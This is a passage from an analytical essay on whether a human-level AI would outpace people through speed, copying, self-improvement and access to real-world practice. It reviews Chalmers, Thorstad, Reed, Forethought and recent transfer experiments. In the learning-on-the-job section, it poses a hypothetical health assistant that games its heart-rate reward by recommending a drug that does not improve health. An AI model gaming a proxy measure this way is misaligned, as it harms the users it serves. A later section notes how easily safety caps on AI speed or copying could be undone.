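| 5,000 | 5,100 | 2.0 times | 94.6 |
| 9,000 | 9,020 | 1.1 times | 90.9 |

Waiting shrinks the machine's lead but never reverses it. Speed therefore matters even to someone who cares only about the quality of the work, because a faster mind gets more practice by any given date. But the machine would lose a lead of 0.9 points if it had slightly clumsier hands or if the person started first. In a domain where nine-tenths of the practice is waiting, the machine would need 36 years to match someone with 40 years of experience.

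Machines can also work longer hours. A person who practises for 2,000 hours a year needs five years to reach 10,000 hours. The fast mind's 1,180 hours would take it 49 days if it could practise day and night.

Waiting slows the machine even less if it has many skills to learn, because it can practise one while it waits for another. If each of 100 skills takes 9,000 hours of active practice and 1,000 hours of waiting, the fast mind needs 180 hours of practice per skill, or 18,000 hours in all, which is about two years without a break. If all the waiting fits into that time, the machine needs no more. A person who used the waiting just as well would need 900,000 hours, or 450 working years. The machine is again 50 times faster, though it would need enough kitchens, workshops and clinics to practise in at the same time.

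Processors are about ten million times as fast as neurons, but a human-level machine may not think anything like ten million times as fast as a person. A brain does a huge number of things at once but, by Bostrom's estimate, does not much more than a hundred steps in a row in under a second. A computer may have to do much of that parallel work one step after another. Sotala adds that recent hardware improvements have come more from adding processors than from making each one faster. Extra processors might let a mind consider more things at once without making it think any faster.

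### Copying a trained mind

People take two or three decades to become productive, and Sotala cites an estimate that raising a child in the United States costs $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years. Once one machine has learned a job, a copy costs only the hardware to run it. This is a huge economic advantage, but it doesn't make the machine more skilled. A company that makes 10,000 copies of a mediocre baker can sell far more bread of the same mediocre quality.

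Copies can raise skill if they share the practice. Suppose the 1,000 hours of waiting come from baking 1,000 loaves, one at a time, for an hour each. With 100 ovens, 100 copies can bake the loaves in ten batches and wait ten hours. If they also divide the other 9,000 hours of practice perfectly and pool their results without losing any time, each copy needs 1.8 hours for its part. But baking in batches works only if the copies can plan all 100 loaves in a batch before tasting any of them. If each recipe depends on how the last loaf came out, the waiting still takes 1,000 hours.

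Some trials can't be split at all. For example, nobody can find out in less than five years whether a new artificial hip lasts five years.

| What the learner waits for | One mind at 50 times human speed | 100 copies at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 one-hour trials, in batches of 100 | 1,180 hours | 12 hours |
| 1,000 one-hour trials, each depending on the last | 1,180 hours | 1,002 hours |
| One five-year trial | 5 years | 5 years |

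A hundred copies of the machine could test a hundred artificial hip designs at once, but they would still have to wait five years for the results. If the next design depends on those results, testing it will take another five years. The machine would still learn more than any one surgeon could, but it would have much less of an advantage over the whole profession, because hospitals already run trials at the same time and publish the results.

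*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 forum post, argues that new technology can't arrive faster than people or machines can test real physical systems, and that computer simulations can't replace most of these tests. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a case where testing would be fast. An AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which return the finished protein within 72 hours. Ten rounds, each depending on the last, would take a month however fast the AI thinks, though that is short compared with most human research projects. How much testing slows down a fast-thinking AI depends on how long each trial takes and how many have to happen in sequence.

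### Combining what the copies learn

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that a human being is not an AGI. People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, so they depend on continual learning. He imagines that developers might release something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager and very good student who doesn't know much yet. It would have to learn programming or medicine on the job, by trial and error. This is close to Wang's idea of a general-purpose child that grows into a special-purpose adult.

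Patel then argued that pooled experience would make such a learner superintelligent. If copies of one model learned every job in the economy at the same time and then combined what they had learned, a single model could do all those jobs. No AI would have to improve its own software. Sutskever replied that rapid economic growth was likely, but that it was hard to say how rapid, because the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds.

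Pooling experience could give the machine depth in one job as well as breadth. Suppose 100 copies each read X-rays for 2,000 hours, about a working year, at human speed. If they pool everything, each can draw on 200,000 hours of experience, compared with 80,000 for a person at the end of a 40-year career. On the same learning curve, the copies reach a skill of 99.5 and the veteran 98.8. But if each copy absorbs only 30% of what the others learned, it has the equivalent of 61,400 hours and a skill of 98.4, still below the veteran's. To match the veteran, each copy has to absorb about 40% of the others' experience.

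Bostrom suggested that a billion copies of a program could synchronise their databases, so that each knew everything any of them had learned in the previous hour. But he added that minds can swap memories directly only if they store them in a standard format. He didn't expect this to work for the first brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains.

Patel thinks a system that learns like a person and can also merge with its copies should be physically possible, because humans and digital computers are both possible. This is plausible, but the existence of each doesn't prove that one system can have the strengths of both. For example, a system may learn well because it spreads each skill across its whole memory, which could also make its skills hard to combine with another copy's.

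Merging copies can erase what they learned. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters. Suppose a parameter starts at 5. One copy raises it to 8 while learning law, and another lowers it to 2 while learning medicine. If engineers merge the copies by averaging, the parameter returns to 5 and both changes are lost. Better methods may avoid this, but they still have to deal with the conflicting changes.

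Pooling experience can make predictions worse, even when the shared record is perfect. The two copies of NARS, Wang's reasoning program, that watched birds in a wood and on an Antarctic beach saw 20 birds between them, ten of which flew. If they add up their evidence, the frequency of "birds can fly" becomes 0.5 and the confidence rises from 0.91 to 20/21, or about 0.95. But the merged copy will guess worse in the wood than the copy that stayed there, and worse on the beach than the other copy. Pooling helps only if the merged copy remembers where it saw each bird.

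Current neural networks also often lose skill at earlier tasks when they learn a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026), a paper about models that learn from feedback while in use, reports that language models forget too, and cites a 2025 study in which larger models forgot more. One remedy is rehearsal, in which the model keeps practising examples from earlier tasks. The method in *CLaaS* stores experiences from the model's work and trains the model on them again. Rehearsal takes time and memory. If a model repeats one old example for every new one, only half its training goes towards learning something new.

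Researchers are still working on the problem. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites at least eight papers from the same year on continual learning or on editing what a model knows, and *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (2026) followed in October. A human-level machine would presumably forget less than today's models, since people can learn to drive without forgetting how to read. But forgetting less wouldn't solve the separate problem of combining copies that have learned different things.

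### What if the copies can't merge?

If copies can't merge directly, they could still study one another's records. In the X-ray example, each copy would have 198,000 hours of the others' work to go through. At 50 times human speed, that takes 3,960 hours, or 165 days without a break. Speed can therefore partly make up for not merging, but the records may be less useful than first-hand practice. A commenter on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* points out that data about a world without a particular agent may not teach that agent as much as its own actions would.

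A company could also keep the copies separate and send each task to the one that has learned the job. Sotala describes a version of this in which minds share self-contained skill modules, so that one mind masters a skill and the others install it. If skills can't be separated into modules, the company can keep a thousand specialists and send X-rays to the copy that has learned radiology. This would give it an expert for every job without merging the copies. But a problem involving both law and medicine would still require two specialists to explain things to each other, as human specialists do. A collection like this also resembles a firm more than a single mind, so the fair comparison is with a firm of human specialists.

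Sutskever expects AI companies to specialise. Once one company has put a lot of computing power and experience into becoming very good at litigation, for example, he thinks its competitors won't want to learn it from scratch. Patel objected that the first company to get the human-like learner could assign a copy to every job. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said he had a strong intuition that things wouldn't go that way. His argument is about what is profitable, so it doesn't rule out a single company covering every job if it were willing to pay.

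He gave a better reason to doubt the value of copies when Patel asked what a million copies of Sutskever could achieve. He expected diminishing returns, because research needs people who think differently. Some statistics support him. Suppose several people estimate the same quantity, each person's average squared error is 1, and nobody tends to guess too high or too low. If the errors have a correlation of r, the average of n estimates has an expected squared error of

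r + (1 − r) ÷ n

Averaging the estimates of ten people with unrelated errors reduces the variance of the error to 0.1 times that of one person. Ten copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduce it only to 0.55, and even a million copies can't get it below 0.5. Ten independent people would therefore beat a million copies at this task. Copies that have had different experiences will make less similar mistakes, so giving them different jobs could also help.

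### Could a human-level machine lead to a better learner?

So far the machine's learning ability has stayed the same. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that it wouldn't stay the same for long. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

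1. Someone will create AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". Defeaters are things like wars, bans or a lack of interest that would stop people or machines from building what they can.

The second premise matters most here, because it leads from human-level to superhuman intelligence. Chalmers supports it with another argument:

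1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, we will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will produce AI+.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. The second and third steps follow from this definition, so the argument depends on the first. Not every method is extendible. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, but Chalmers points out that getting better at reproduction wouldn't make their children geniuses. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain isn't necessarily more intelligent. But almost every program so far has had room for improvement, and Chalmers expects the same of machine learning and artificial evolution. He also thinks that emulated brains would help people find an extendible method.

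The first step is plausible, but a method can work well up to the human level and then stall. For example, if a machine learns only by imitating people, better imitation brings it closer to human ability but not past it. To go further, it would need another source of improvement, such as practice with feedback. So even if a method produces human-level AI, extending it may not produce AI+.

For the third premise, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. Chalmers accepts that returns might diminish instead. If the gain halved with each generation,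 from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain would be only about 21%.

A machine that learned 21% more efficiently than people would be nowhere near AI++, but it might be superior in every domain. It would be ahead of people wherever the two had equal experience and equally good senses and bodies.

Chalmers also doesn't assume that improvement in one ability spreads to all the others. In a second version of his argument, he replaces intelligence with two abilities. The first, such as programming, makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability. The second is whatever else we care about, such as science, and it grows only if it correlates with the first. He leaves open how strong such correlations are and calls weak ones a possible obstacle. So even if machines became extremely good at programming, it wouldn't follow that they were better than us at comforting a frightened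 child. Chalmers answers that a great programmer may be good at designing *other* systems that have the missing ability. That works only if someone can design the ability without first needing slowly acquired experience.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He denies that we have good reason to expect them to become orders of magnitude more intelligent soon afterwards. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell by a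 factor of 18. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove this problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder for anyone.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can run faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, as with the 1,000 hours of waiting. AI research needs chips, which depend on mines, factories and power stations that take time to build. Physics also limits how much smaller transistors can get, since the best are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

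His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement.

The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale used to measure skill. Players are usually rated in Elo points, and every 400 points of advantage multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo but exponentially by that ratio. Chalmers noted that an argument like his can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of the same measure. The choice of scale affects how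 much better than people a machine seems, but not whether it is better.

Software can also improve without better hardware. Sotala cites a US presidential advisory council's report that computers solved a standard production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This is one favourable example, but it shows that progress wouldn't have to stop if chips improved more slowly.

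Thorstad makes a stronger point about the evidence for proportionality. Chalmers had argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems, since design is a skill that takes more than intelligence.

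Yudkowsky compares the question to a nuclear reactor. Suppose each improvement to an AI lets it make further improvements k times as large. If k is 0.5, the later improvements add up to the size of the first. If k is 0.9, they add up to nine times the first. If k is even slightly above 1, they keep growing until something else stops them. In the first artificial reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky expects k to be well above 1 for AI, because an AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms, which people have never been able to do with their brains. But he presents the size of k as an open problem, and neither he nor Thorstad has measured it. Thorstad's historical data come from human researchers, so they can't show how fast AI systems would improve one another.

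Thorstad's objections are strongest against forecasts of AI++. He acknowledges that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. A machine that matched people's learning ability might need only that much progress to surpass them. If it also ran faster and in more copies, it might surpass them without any improvement in learning ability.

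### Could engineers leave the advantages out?

Speed, copying and shared memory come from digital hardware, not from human-level thinking, so a designer could in principle leave them out. Yampolskiy, who imagined the human-level AI that can't multiply 317 by 913, refers to research on "artificial stupidity", which catalogues human limits such as forgetting the name of someone we have just met. A designer could use a list like this as a specification. The machine would run at the speed of a brain, hold only a few items in working memory, and have one body and the experience of one lifetime. The designer would also have to forbid copying the machine, and keep it from using a calculator whenever the people it was compared with had none.

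Such a machine would have no more experience than a person, and no way to get more. It would be better than people at some things and worse at others, just as any person is compared with other people. This is the clearest case against the idea that human-level thinking by itself makes a machine better than people at everything. But it is hard to see who would pay for such a machine, since a company that could run its software faster would give up most of the profit by not doing so.

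Other people have proposed limits for safety, though not necessarily at the human level. Sutskever told Patel that it would help if someone could cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, but he wasn't sure how. Chalmers thought AI systems that lack some abilities, such as setting their own goals, might be a useful first step. He expected this approach to be "unstable in the long run", because someone would eventually build a machine with abilities like ours and then enhance it.

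A cap on speed or copying would be especially easy to undo. Making a person think 50 times faster would require redesigning the brain, but the owner of a capped machine might only have to change a setting or buy more computers. Sotala warns that even if a lack of hardware kept digital minds level with people for years, one breakthrough could end that balance. Every developer would also have to accept the cap. When Chalmers discussed the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government wouldn't try to prevent human-level or superhuman AI, because another country might then build it first.

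## Which skills need experience that only the world can supply?

Speed and copying give a machine more practice only if it has something to practise on. A machine can practise chess by playing against itself, but it can't learn how another government would react by negotiating a peace treaty with itself. The table sorts domains by where a learner can get practice.

| Source of practice | Examples | How the learner finds out how well it did |
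|---|---|---|
| A perfect simulator | Chess, Go | The rules determine the winner |
| An automatic checker | Formal proofs, much of programming | A program accepts or rejects the work |
| Records of the task itself | Translation, reading X-rays | It compares its answer with the recorded one |
| Records that only describe the task | Closing a business deal, managing a kitchen | Someone has to try it and see |
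| Slow or unique events | Designing artificial hips, running a firm, diplomacy | The result takes years or comes only once |

Most jobs belong in several rows. For example, a programmer's code passes or fails its tests within seconds, but finding out whether customers want the program may take a year.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

Machines learn best from perfect simulators, and AlphaGo Zero is the clearest case. It surpassed every human Go player in three days. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list everything they built into it. They gave it the rules and a way to score finished games. They also told it that the board is a 19 by 19 grid and that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change the game. They gave it no human games to study.

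The program combined a neural network with a search. For any position, the network produced a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network. The search returned most often to the moves that looked best, so each move's share of the visits, π, was usually a better guide than p, and the program used π to choose its move. At the end of the game, the rules determined the result z, which was 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

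Training then adjusted the network to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The sum covers all possible moves, and the full formula adds a penalty for very large parameters. The first part trains the network to predict who will win. The second trains it to give each move a probability closer to that move's share of the search's visits. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search visits them 400, 1,100 and 100 times. The visit shares are about 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06, so training shifts the network towards the second move. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the search results then become better training data for the network.

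AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to match that. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

Silver and his co-authors also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught program did, but within a day of practice the self-taught program was playing better Go.

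AlphaGo Zero's method relies on several features of Go. The search needs exact rules, or it would plan for positions that could never arise. The training needs a clear winner. Mistakes also have to be harmless, because AlphaGo Zero began by playing at random, and a machine could not safely learn surgery on patients that way. Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the whole board.

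Some of these conditions turned out to be less strict than others. *Mastering the Game of Go* covered one game, but *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that a more general version, AlphaZero, reached a superhuman level in several games within 24 hours. Self-play has also succeeded in poker and Stratego, where players hide information from each other, according to Silver and Sutton (2025) in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. But in all these games a computer can simulate what happens next and work out who won.

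### Checkers and records

In mathematics, a program that checks proofs can take the place of a referee. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker can't be used to judge which theorems are worth proving, so it supplies practice for only part of a mathematician's job.

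A machine can quickly learn to imitate people at a task if they have left records of it, such as millions of translated documents. Records of the outcomes are more useful, because they can help the machine do better than those people. If a hospital keeps each X-ray with the result of a later biopsy, a machine can learn from the cases that the doctors got wrong.

Other tasks leave few records of this kind. Many people have written about how to negotiate, but hardly anyone has published every message, phone call and private calculation from a negotiation along with its result. A recent argument concerns whether machines can become good at such tasks without doing them.

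### Reed's argument

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the forecast that AI systems will soon become superintelligent in every domain once they can do AI research themselves. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would get better and better test scores without getting much better at most real work. His argument has four premises:

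1. Becoming good at a task nearly always takes practice.
2. For most tasks, AI companies don't have data that their models could practise on.
3. Learning more from each piece of data won't help, because most of the relevant data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations can't replace it.

He concludes that machines will become superhuman in most domains only after companies have put them to work throughout the economy. This is a reason, missing from Wang's position, to think that machines' shortage of experience will last.

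Reed supports the first premise by pointing to AI systems' uneven abilities. He says a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models. Mechanize says each environment takes one engineer a week and corrects a single failure. Reed thinks that if practice in one domain greatly improved the others, AI companies would have shown this by now and wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time. This is evidence that practice in one domain doesn't fully carry over to others, but companies might also pay for targeted practice because it is the quickest way to improve a product.

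To support the second premise, Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work. Programmers have published huge amounts of their actual work as code, but for most other tasks, he says, the internet contains only advice and commentary. Training a model on that material is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. There is no "Github for closing a Series B", meaning no public archive of the work that goes into raising investment. Reed admits that his claim about the data that companies have is partly a guess.

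The learning curve from the earlier examples, 100 × h ÷ (h + 1,000), shows why the third premise is partly right. If a learner gets 100 times as much from each hour of practice, its skill after h hours is 100 × h ÷ (h + 10).

| Hours of relevant practice | Ordinary learner's skill | Efficient learner's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 99 |

Efficiency makes no difference without relevant practice, but it matters a great deal with even a little, and the amount is rarely exactly zero. Suppose an hour of other work counts as only a hundredth of an hour of negotiating practice. After 100,000 hours of other work, the ordinary learner would have a negotiating skill of 50 and the efficient one 99. Reed's third premise therefore depends on how much other experience transfers.

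The first of Reed's two reasons for the fourth premise is that AI systems in a data centre couldn't tell whether they were really improving. SWE-bench tests how well AI systems fix problems in real software, and Reed reports that the people who maintain that software would reject almost half of the solutions its automatic graders accept. If a test can be this unreliable in programming, where checking is comparatively easy, a test of how well a machine would run for president would probably be even less reliable.

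Reed's other, more speculative reason is that customers often reveal what they want only when someone offers them a choice, so a simulator can't contain those preferences beforehand. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but by about the fifth minute of the game his plans are no use for predicting what will happen.

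The point holds for a new product in a new market. But shops already have records of billions of purchases, and a machine that had studied them could make good guesses about many new products. A market simulator can't be perfect, because people haven't revealed all their preferences, but a rough one may still be useful.

### Can the ability to learn transfer when skills don't?

A commenter on Reed's essay replied that companies will first deploy AI in industries where deployment is easy, and that data from those industries may help models generalise better. Four months after the essay, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) answered arguments of this kind more fully, though it did not name Reed.

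Forethought's main point is that a way of learning can transfer even when the skills it produces don't. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm that trained it can train another network to play Go well. The transformer, a network design that engineers developed for text, also works for sounds, images and robot control. Human brains evolved for hunting on the savanna but can learn string theory. So if AI systems in a data centre discovered a much more efficient way to learn, Forethought expects that it would work outside the data centre too. An AI system would still start a new job without the skills, but it would learn them at least as quickly as a person does.

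Reed anticipated this reply. He doubts that anyone could perfect a general learning method without testing it on a wide variety of real problems, which evolution had. Forethought answers that AI companies could develop a method on some digital tasks and then test it on very different ones. If it worked on coding and maths, they could try it on the video game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and confusing government computer systems, and then on a few real jobs.

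Success on such varied tasks would be good evidence that a machine could learn most office work. It would be weaker evidence that the machine could learn work where results take months, since nearly all these tests give feedback within minutes or hours. Still, a machine might learn such work without having been prepared for it, just as people learned to run clinical trials even though their brains didn't evolve for that.

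Forethought accepts that machines would still need real-world data, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much and how soon. It calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, machines would have 300 years of experience of every job. At normal working hours, that is about 670,000 hours, or more than eight full careers.

The recordings would be very useful for learning what a nurse or an accountant does all day, but they would never show both a decision and a result that came more than four months later. A thousand surgeons could record thousands of hip operations without showing whether any of the hips lasted five years. To learn that, a machine would have to wait for the results or use older medical records, if hospitals had kept the right details.

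Companies may also refuse to share their data because it often gives them an edge over competitors. Forethought suggests that an AI company could pay them a very high price for it, or train a separate model that only the company supplying the data may use. A separate model would protect the supplier's advantage but prevent the AI company from pooling experience across firms. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the rapid progress in the data centre. Even if that guess is right, the best people might still do some of the work better than AI.

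### Does training in one domain improve others?

Recent experiments with reinforcement learning help show how much skill carries over from domains with automatic checkers to others. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the least encouraging results. It compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 tests in maths, programming, law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. The training raised accuracy by 2.87 percentage points in the domains it covered, but lowered it by 3.19 points in the others.

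Those models came from different developers who used different methods, so Hu and colleagues also trained one small model in three ways, on 40,000 problems each in maths, programming or other subjects that require knowledge and judgement. Training on maths helped with programming, and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-based subjects helped with maths and programming, but not reliably with other knowledge-based subjects.

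*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found more transfer. The researchers trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. Some copies practised maths and earned a reward for correct answers. Others practised open-ended conversation, and a second model trained on human preferences scored their replies.

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) used a much larger model and longer tasks. They trained the model on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and other office tools. They also tested it on software engineering, which none of the training tasks involved. The table gives percentage scores from both experiments.

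| Experiment | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Maths | Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 |
| Yin and colleagues | Conversation | Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.3 |
| Yin and colleagues | Maths | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 |
| Yin and colleagues | Conversation | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 61.2 |
| Mehta and colleagues | Office tasks | New tasks of the same kind | 10.0 | 27.5 |
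| Mehta and colleagues | Office tasks | Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Mehta and colleagues | Office tasks | Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2) | 44.9 | 47.7 |

In both experiments, skill carried over to other domains, but not enough to replace practice in those domains. Maths practice and conversation practice improved programming equally, but maths practice improved conversation less than half as much as conversation practice did. The office training raised scores on software repair by about a third as many points as it raised scores on new office tasks.

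Yin's team may have found more transfer than Hu's because the two teams started with different kinds of models. Yin's team mainly used a model not yet trained to follow instructions, so any training that taught it to respond carefully might have helped it with everything. The models in *Breaking Barriers* could already follow instructions, so they had less to gain from learning such general habits.

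Mehta's team looked for such habits by comparing how the model worked before and after training. On the software repairs, it formally tested its work in 73% of attempts, up from 38%. It also looked up the same information less often. Checking your work is useful in both spreadsheets and software, so this resembles transfer in people, which also seems to depend on what two tasks have in common. But Mehta's team ran the training only once, and the model first learned by imitating a stronger one, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

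More varied practice may help. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) examined five environments and found that agents generalised substantially better after training in several of them. Another study of agents, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), calls for research with more domains and model sizes to test whether its findings hold generally.

These experiments weaken Reed's first premise, because models can improve at a task they haven't practised. But the improvements are uneven, and every test could be scored soon after the model finished. None measured a long-term outcome, such as whether a company was still in business three years after taking a model's advice, so they provide little evidence about the domains where practice is hardest to get.

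### Learning on the job

Machines could also get their experience by working. Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, and Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems should learn mainly from such experience. They think AI has gained a lot from imitating people but can't get beyond what people already know that way. For the same reason, they want to change how machines are rewarded. If an expert rates cake recipes just by reading them, a machine can't learn that a recipe the expert dislikes would taste better, but it can if people bake the cake and report how it tastes.

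Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn continuously over months or years, act directly on the world through computers and machines, and get their rewards from measurable results. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. But any such measure can mislead, as when an assistant rewarded for a low resting heart rate recommends a drug that lowers it without making the user healthier. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback change the reward over time. This should correct mistakes that users notice, but not ones that take decades to show.

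They also want agents to build a world model, a simulator that the agent learns from its own experience and uses to predict the effects of its actions. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, is a precedent. It matched AlphaZero's level in board games without being given the rules for its planning, and learned how the games behave by playing them. But it had an exact copy of each game, which it could play any number of times.

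A machine learning to run restaurants could build a similar model from its customers' orders, try out thousands of menus in simulation, and offer real customers only the best few. It would still need real practice, but less of it. The model would be least reliable about dishes unlike any the customers had ordered before, where Reed's point about unrevealed preferences applies. Some researchers doubt that machines should rely much on artificial experience. Sutton now runs a company, Oak Lab, that aims to build agents that learn continuously, and Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he and his co-founder Khurram Javed consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

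Yudkowsky saw no sharp boundary between Go and everything else that people learn. In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, he wrote that human civilisation "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play", since nobody else was there to teach us. This is a good reason to think that a machine could learn any human skill from experience. But civilisation learned in the real world over thousands of years, so the comparison doesn't show that a machine could do the same quickly or inside a data centre.

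Silver and Sutton accept that some kinds of learning can go only as fast as events in the world allow. Even if AI designs a new drug, the trials will still take time, and they think such delays may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself. They also acknowledge that the game-playing systems never moved from simulations with one clear reward to open-ended problems in the real world. They propose a way to make that move, but the successes they cite come mostly from games, mathematics and programming.

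### How long could people stay ahead?

Scarce feedback limits people as well as machines. A diplomat may deal with only two or three major crises in a career, and the founder of a new restaurant doesn't know what customers will order until it opens. A machine that learned as well as a person and had read the records of every past crisis might do better than the diplomat, even if it had never handled one. Scarce feedback therefore favours people only if they have useful experience that the machine can't get, such as 20 years of knowing the negotiator on the other side.

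That makes Reed's argument strongest against a machine that never leaves the data centre. If its owner lets it run a restaurant, it can learn customers' preferences the same way a human founder does. Reed doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, and he doubts that the world will look remotely normal in 50 years. He expects progress to depend on putting AI to work in one industry after another, and he thinks the organisations that hold data about real work have more power than they realise.

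The delay would vary by domain. It was three days for Go. If Forethought is right, it would be about a year for most work in competitive industries after a major advance in learning. Learning which artificial hips last would take years, unless old records already showed this. In some domains the delay would also depend on permission. A government might never let a machine negotiate its treaties, and its diplomats could then stay ahead even if the machine could have learned to do the job better.

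## What do the strengths and weaknesses of current AI systems show?

If machines overtake people only where they can get enough practice, they should be far ahead in some domains and behind in others. By late 2026 their record was very uneven, but not quite in the way this predicts. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts. But when it was given sets of easy questions about pictures, it got every question right in only about half of the sets. Practice at a task like counting the mugs in a picture is easy to get, because anyone can take many photographs and check the answers the same day. In diplomacy, by contrast, feedback is slow and private.

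### Open problems in mathematics

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a proof, found by an internal version of Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about operators, rules that turn each vector (an arrow with a length and a direction) into another vector. For example, stretching a rubber sheet to twice its width tilts most arrows drawn on it towards the horizontal, but a horizontal arrow stays horizontal. The horizontal line is an invariant subspace, a smaller flat part of the space that the operator never moves anything out of.

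Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. The question concerns infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert spaces that are separable, meaning that some countable list of points comes as close as we like to every point. An operator T is bounded if it never stretches a vector by more than some fixed factor. A subspace M is invariant if T(x) is in M whenever x is, closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points, and nontrivial if it is neither the zero vector alone nor the whole space. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with no such subspace on Banach spaces, which are more general, but the question for Hilbert spaces stayed open. Claude built an operator with no such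 subspace on a Hilbert space, so the answer is no.

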